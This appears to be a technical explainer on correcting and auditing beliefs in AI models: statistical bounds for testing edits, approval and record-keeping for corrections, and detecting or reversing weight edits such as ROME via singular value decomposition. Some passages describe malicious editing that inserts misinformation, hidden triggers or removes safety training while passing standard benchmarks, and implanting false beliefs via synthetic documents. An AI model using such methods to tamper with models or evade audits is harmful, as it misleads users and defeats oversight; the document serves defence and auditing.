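A large residual is also a sign that the direct answer is likely to be wrong. The correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error was between 0.40 and 0.62 in every model. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the residual doesn't show which estimate is worse. When Gemini was incoherent, the estimate built from its separate answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct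 answer had the smaller average error.

Letting a model reason helped greatly in the experiments by Filbry and colleagues, but longer reasoning does not reliably make a model more coherent. In Potash's test, the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

Deleting a source's mistaken record removes evidence about how reliable the source is. If the operator deletes the almanac's entry for Mill Bridge and retrains, the model returns to equal credences in 1920 and 1950 and still gives the almanac's next date a 0.951 probability of being right. If the operator instead keeps the entry and adds the builder's contract, the model learns the bridge's date and lowers that probability to 0.672.

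### What a passed test proves

Suppose the operator lists the consequences of a correction, draws $n$ of them at random, and finds that the model gets all of them right. If the true failure rate on the list is $f$, the probability of this result is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 60 questions the bound is 4.9%, and for 300 it is 1.0%. A single failure among the 60 raises it to 7.7%.

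The bound applies only to the listed consequences. If there are 10,000 of them, a clean result on 60 is still compatible with nearly 500 failures. The test can also miss rare but serious errors. If a failure affects one question in a thousand, a random sample of 60 will miss it 94% of the time. Ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten independent draws, because they tend to pass or fail together.

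Hand-picked questions give no such bound, because nobody knows how likely the tester was to pick a question that fails. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 consequences mention Mill Bridge by name, and the edit works on all of these but fails on 40% of the rest. A tester who writes 60 questions that name Mill Bridge will see a perfect score, although the failure rate across all 10,000 consequences is 36%. Hand-picked questions are better for finding faults, since an experienced tester will look where edits usually break. An operator needs both kinds of question and should report their results separately.

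Repeated attempts weaken a test even if nobody trains on it. An edit with a true failure rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 questions in a random sample. If an engineer tries 20 independent versions with the same failure rate and keeps any that pass, there is a 61% chance that at least one will pass. The engineer can avoid this problem by choosing the final version first and then testing it on newly drawn questions.

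Training directly on a test does more damage, because the model can learn to pass without acquiring what the test was meant to detect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* included a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without naming the prompt as its source, the same behavior the researchers used to measure belief. Scores rose on several new sets of questions, in some cases to the level of ordinary SDF. But on questions that took the true version for granted, the model did slightly worse than before. The researchers warn that high scores after this training may not reflect deep belief. An operator should therefore keep some measures, such as a probe or a set of practical tasks, out of the correction process.

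### Who may issue corrections

Anyone who can edit a predictor to correct it can also tamper with it. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, list misinformation, bias, hidden triggers and the removal of safety training among the known malicious uses of editing. Standard tests may not reveal the tampering. When *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) used ROME to insert misinformation into Llama 3 8B, none of four general scores fell by more than 1.3 points.

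A model should accept a justified correction from its developer and resist a false one from a stranger, but Hase and colleagues point out that standard evaluations don't distinguish the two cases. Evaluations that always reward acceptance favour methods that make a model easy for anyone to change.

With evidential updating, this authority belongs to the people who control the data. In the Scientist AI proposal, the designers of the contextualization process decide which statements count as facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect, and they do not analyze attacks that do this. Permission to enter a fact therefore needs the same protection as permission to change weights.

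A reasonable division of responsibilities would let any user submit evidence, have people who know the subject judge it, and have someone else make the change. The reasons for a correction should also concern whether it is true. If operators edit a predictor whenever its answers lead to results they dislike, they begin to select its beliefs by their consequences, which the Scientist AI training rules forbid.

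### Records of corrections

A record lets a later operator reconsider a correction. It should contain:

- the old and new credences, and how the operator measured them
- the evidence and its source, or the name of whoever vouched for it
- the person who approved the change
- the method, the affected weights and the contexts in which the correction should hold
- the test results, including how the operator chose the questions
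- a date for review.

If a surveyor's report turns out to be wrong, the operator can use the records to find every correction that relied on that surveyor. Whoever retrains the model can also use them to see which edits to repeat.

An operator who stores the change itself can reverse it exactly. With a LoRA correction, the operator can keep its two thin matrices in a separate file and later subtract their product from the weights. This works cleanly only if nobody has trained or edited the model since the correction, because later changes were fitted to a network that included it.

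### Detecting and reversing an edit without a record

If there is no record, the weights themselves may show what somebody changed. Any matrix is a sum of simple rank-one pieces, which the singular value decomposition sorts by size:

$$W'=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{T},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

ROME adds a rank-one component to a weight matrix, and this component must be strong enough to override the old answer. Youssef and colleagues therefore expected it to appear among the edited matrix's largest components, and tried to reverse edits by deleting the top few. The largest component had a similarity of 0.98 to the edit in GPT-2 XL but only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the edit was spread over several components.

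They also used 600 example edits to train part of the network to output the new answer from the edited matrix alone. The table shows results for single ROME edits.

| Model | New answer identified | Original answer restored | New answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

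The reversal figures use the number of deleted pieces that worked best for each model on these same edits, so a defender facing an unknown edit should expect somewhat worse results. An investigator who recovers the answer, such as "infection", also still has to work out which subject the edit concerned.

Deleting the largest pieces removes good corrections along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead shrink only selected entries within those pieces. In one test on GPT-2 XL with ROME, the edits meant to stay kept their answers 74% of the time, compared with 21% when whole pieces were removed. The method needs a list of the edits to reverse, and the researchers expect it to work only when the number of edits is moderate.

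Tests of general performance can detect only some edits. Holmov and colleagues found that single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, whereas 1,000 MEMIT edits made together raised it only to 17.9. They also found that applying their shared mask before editing may protect against new edits, whose success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

Reversing an edit doesn't always require access to the weights. Baser and colleagues used trained prompts, including ones in ordinary text, to steer edited models back towards their earlier answers. This helps auditors, but it could also let a user undo a legitimate correction or recover information that an operator had tried to remove.

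Most of this work concerns locate-and-edit methods. For beliefs implanted by SDF, the nearest equivalent is the adversarial truth probe, which missed many of the plausible falsehoods. An investigator who examines only the weights can't tell a justified edit from a malicious one, because ROME makes the same kind of change whether the new answer is true or false. If an investigator finds an edit that matches no record, the safest response is to restore the last recorded weights and reapply the approved corrections.
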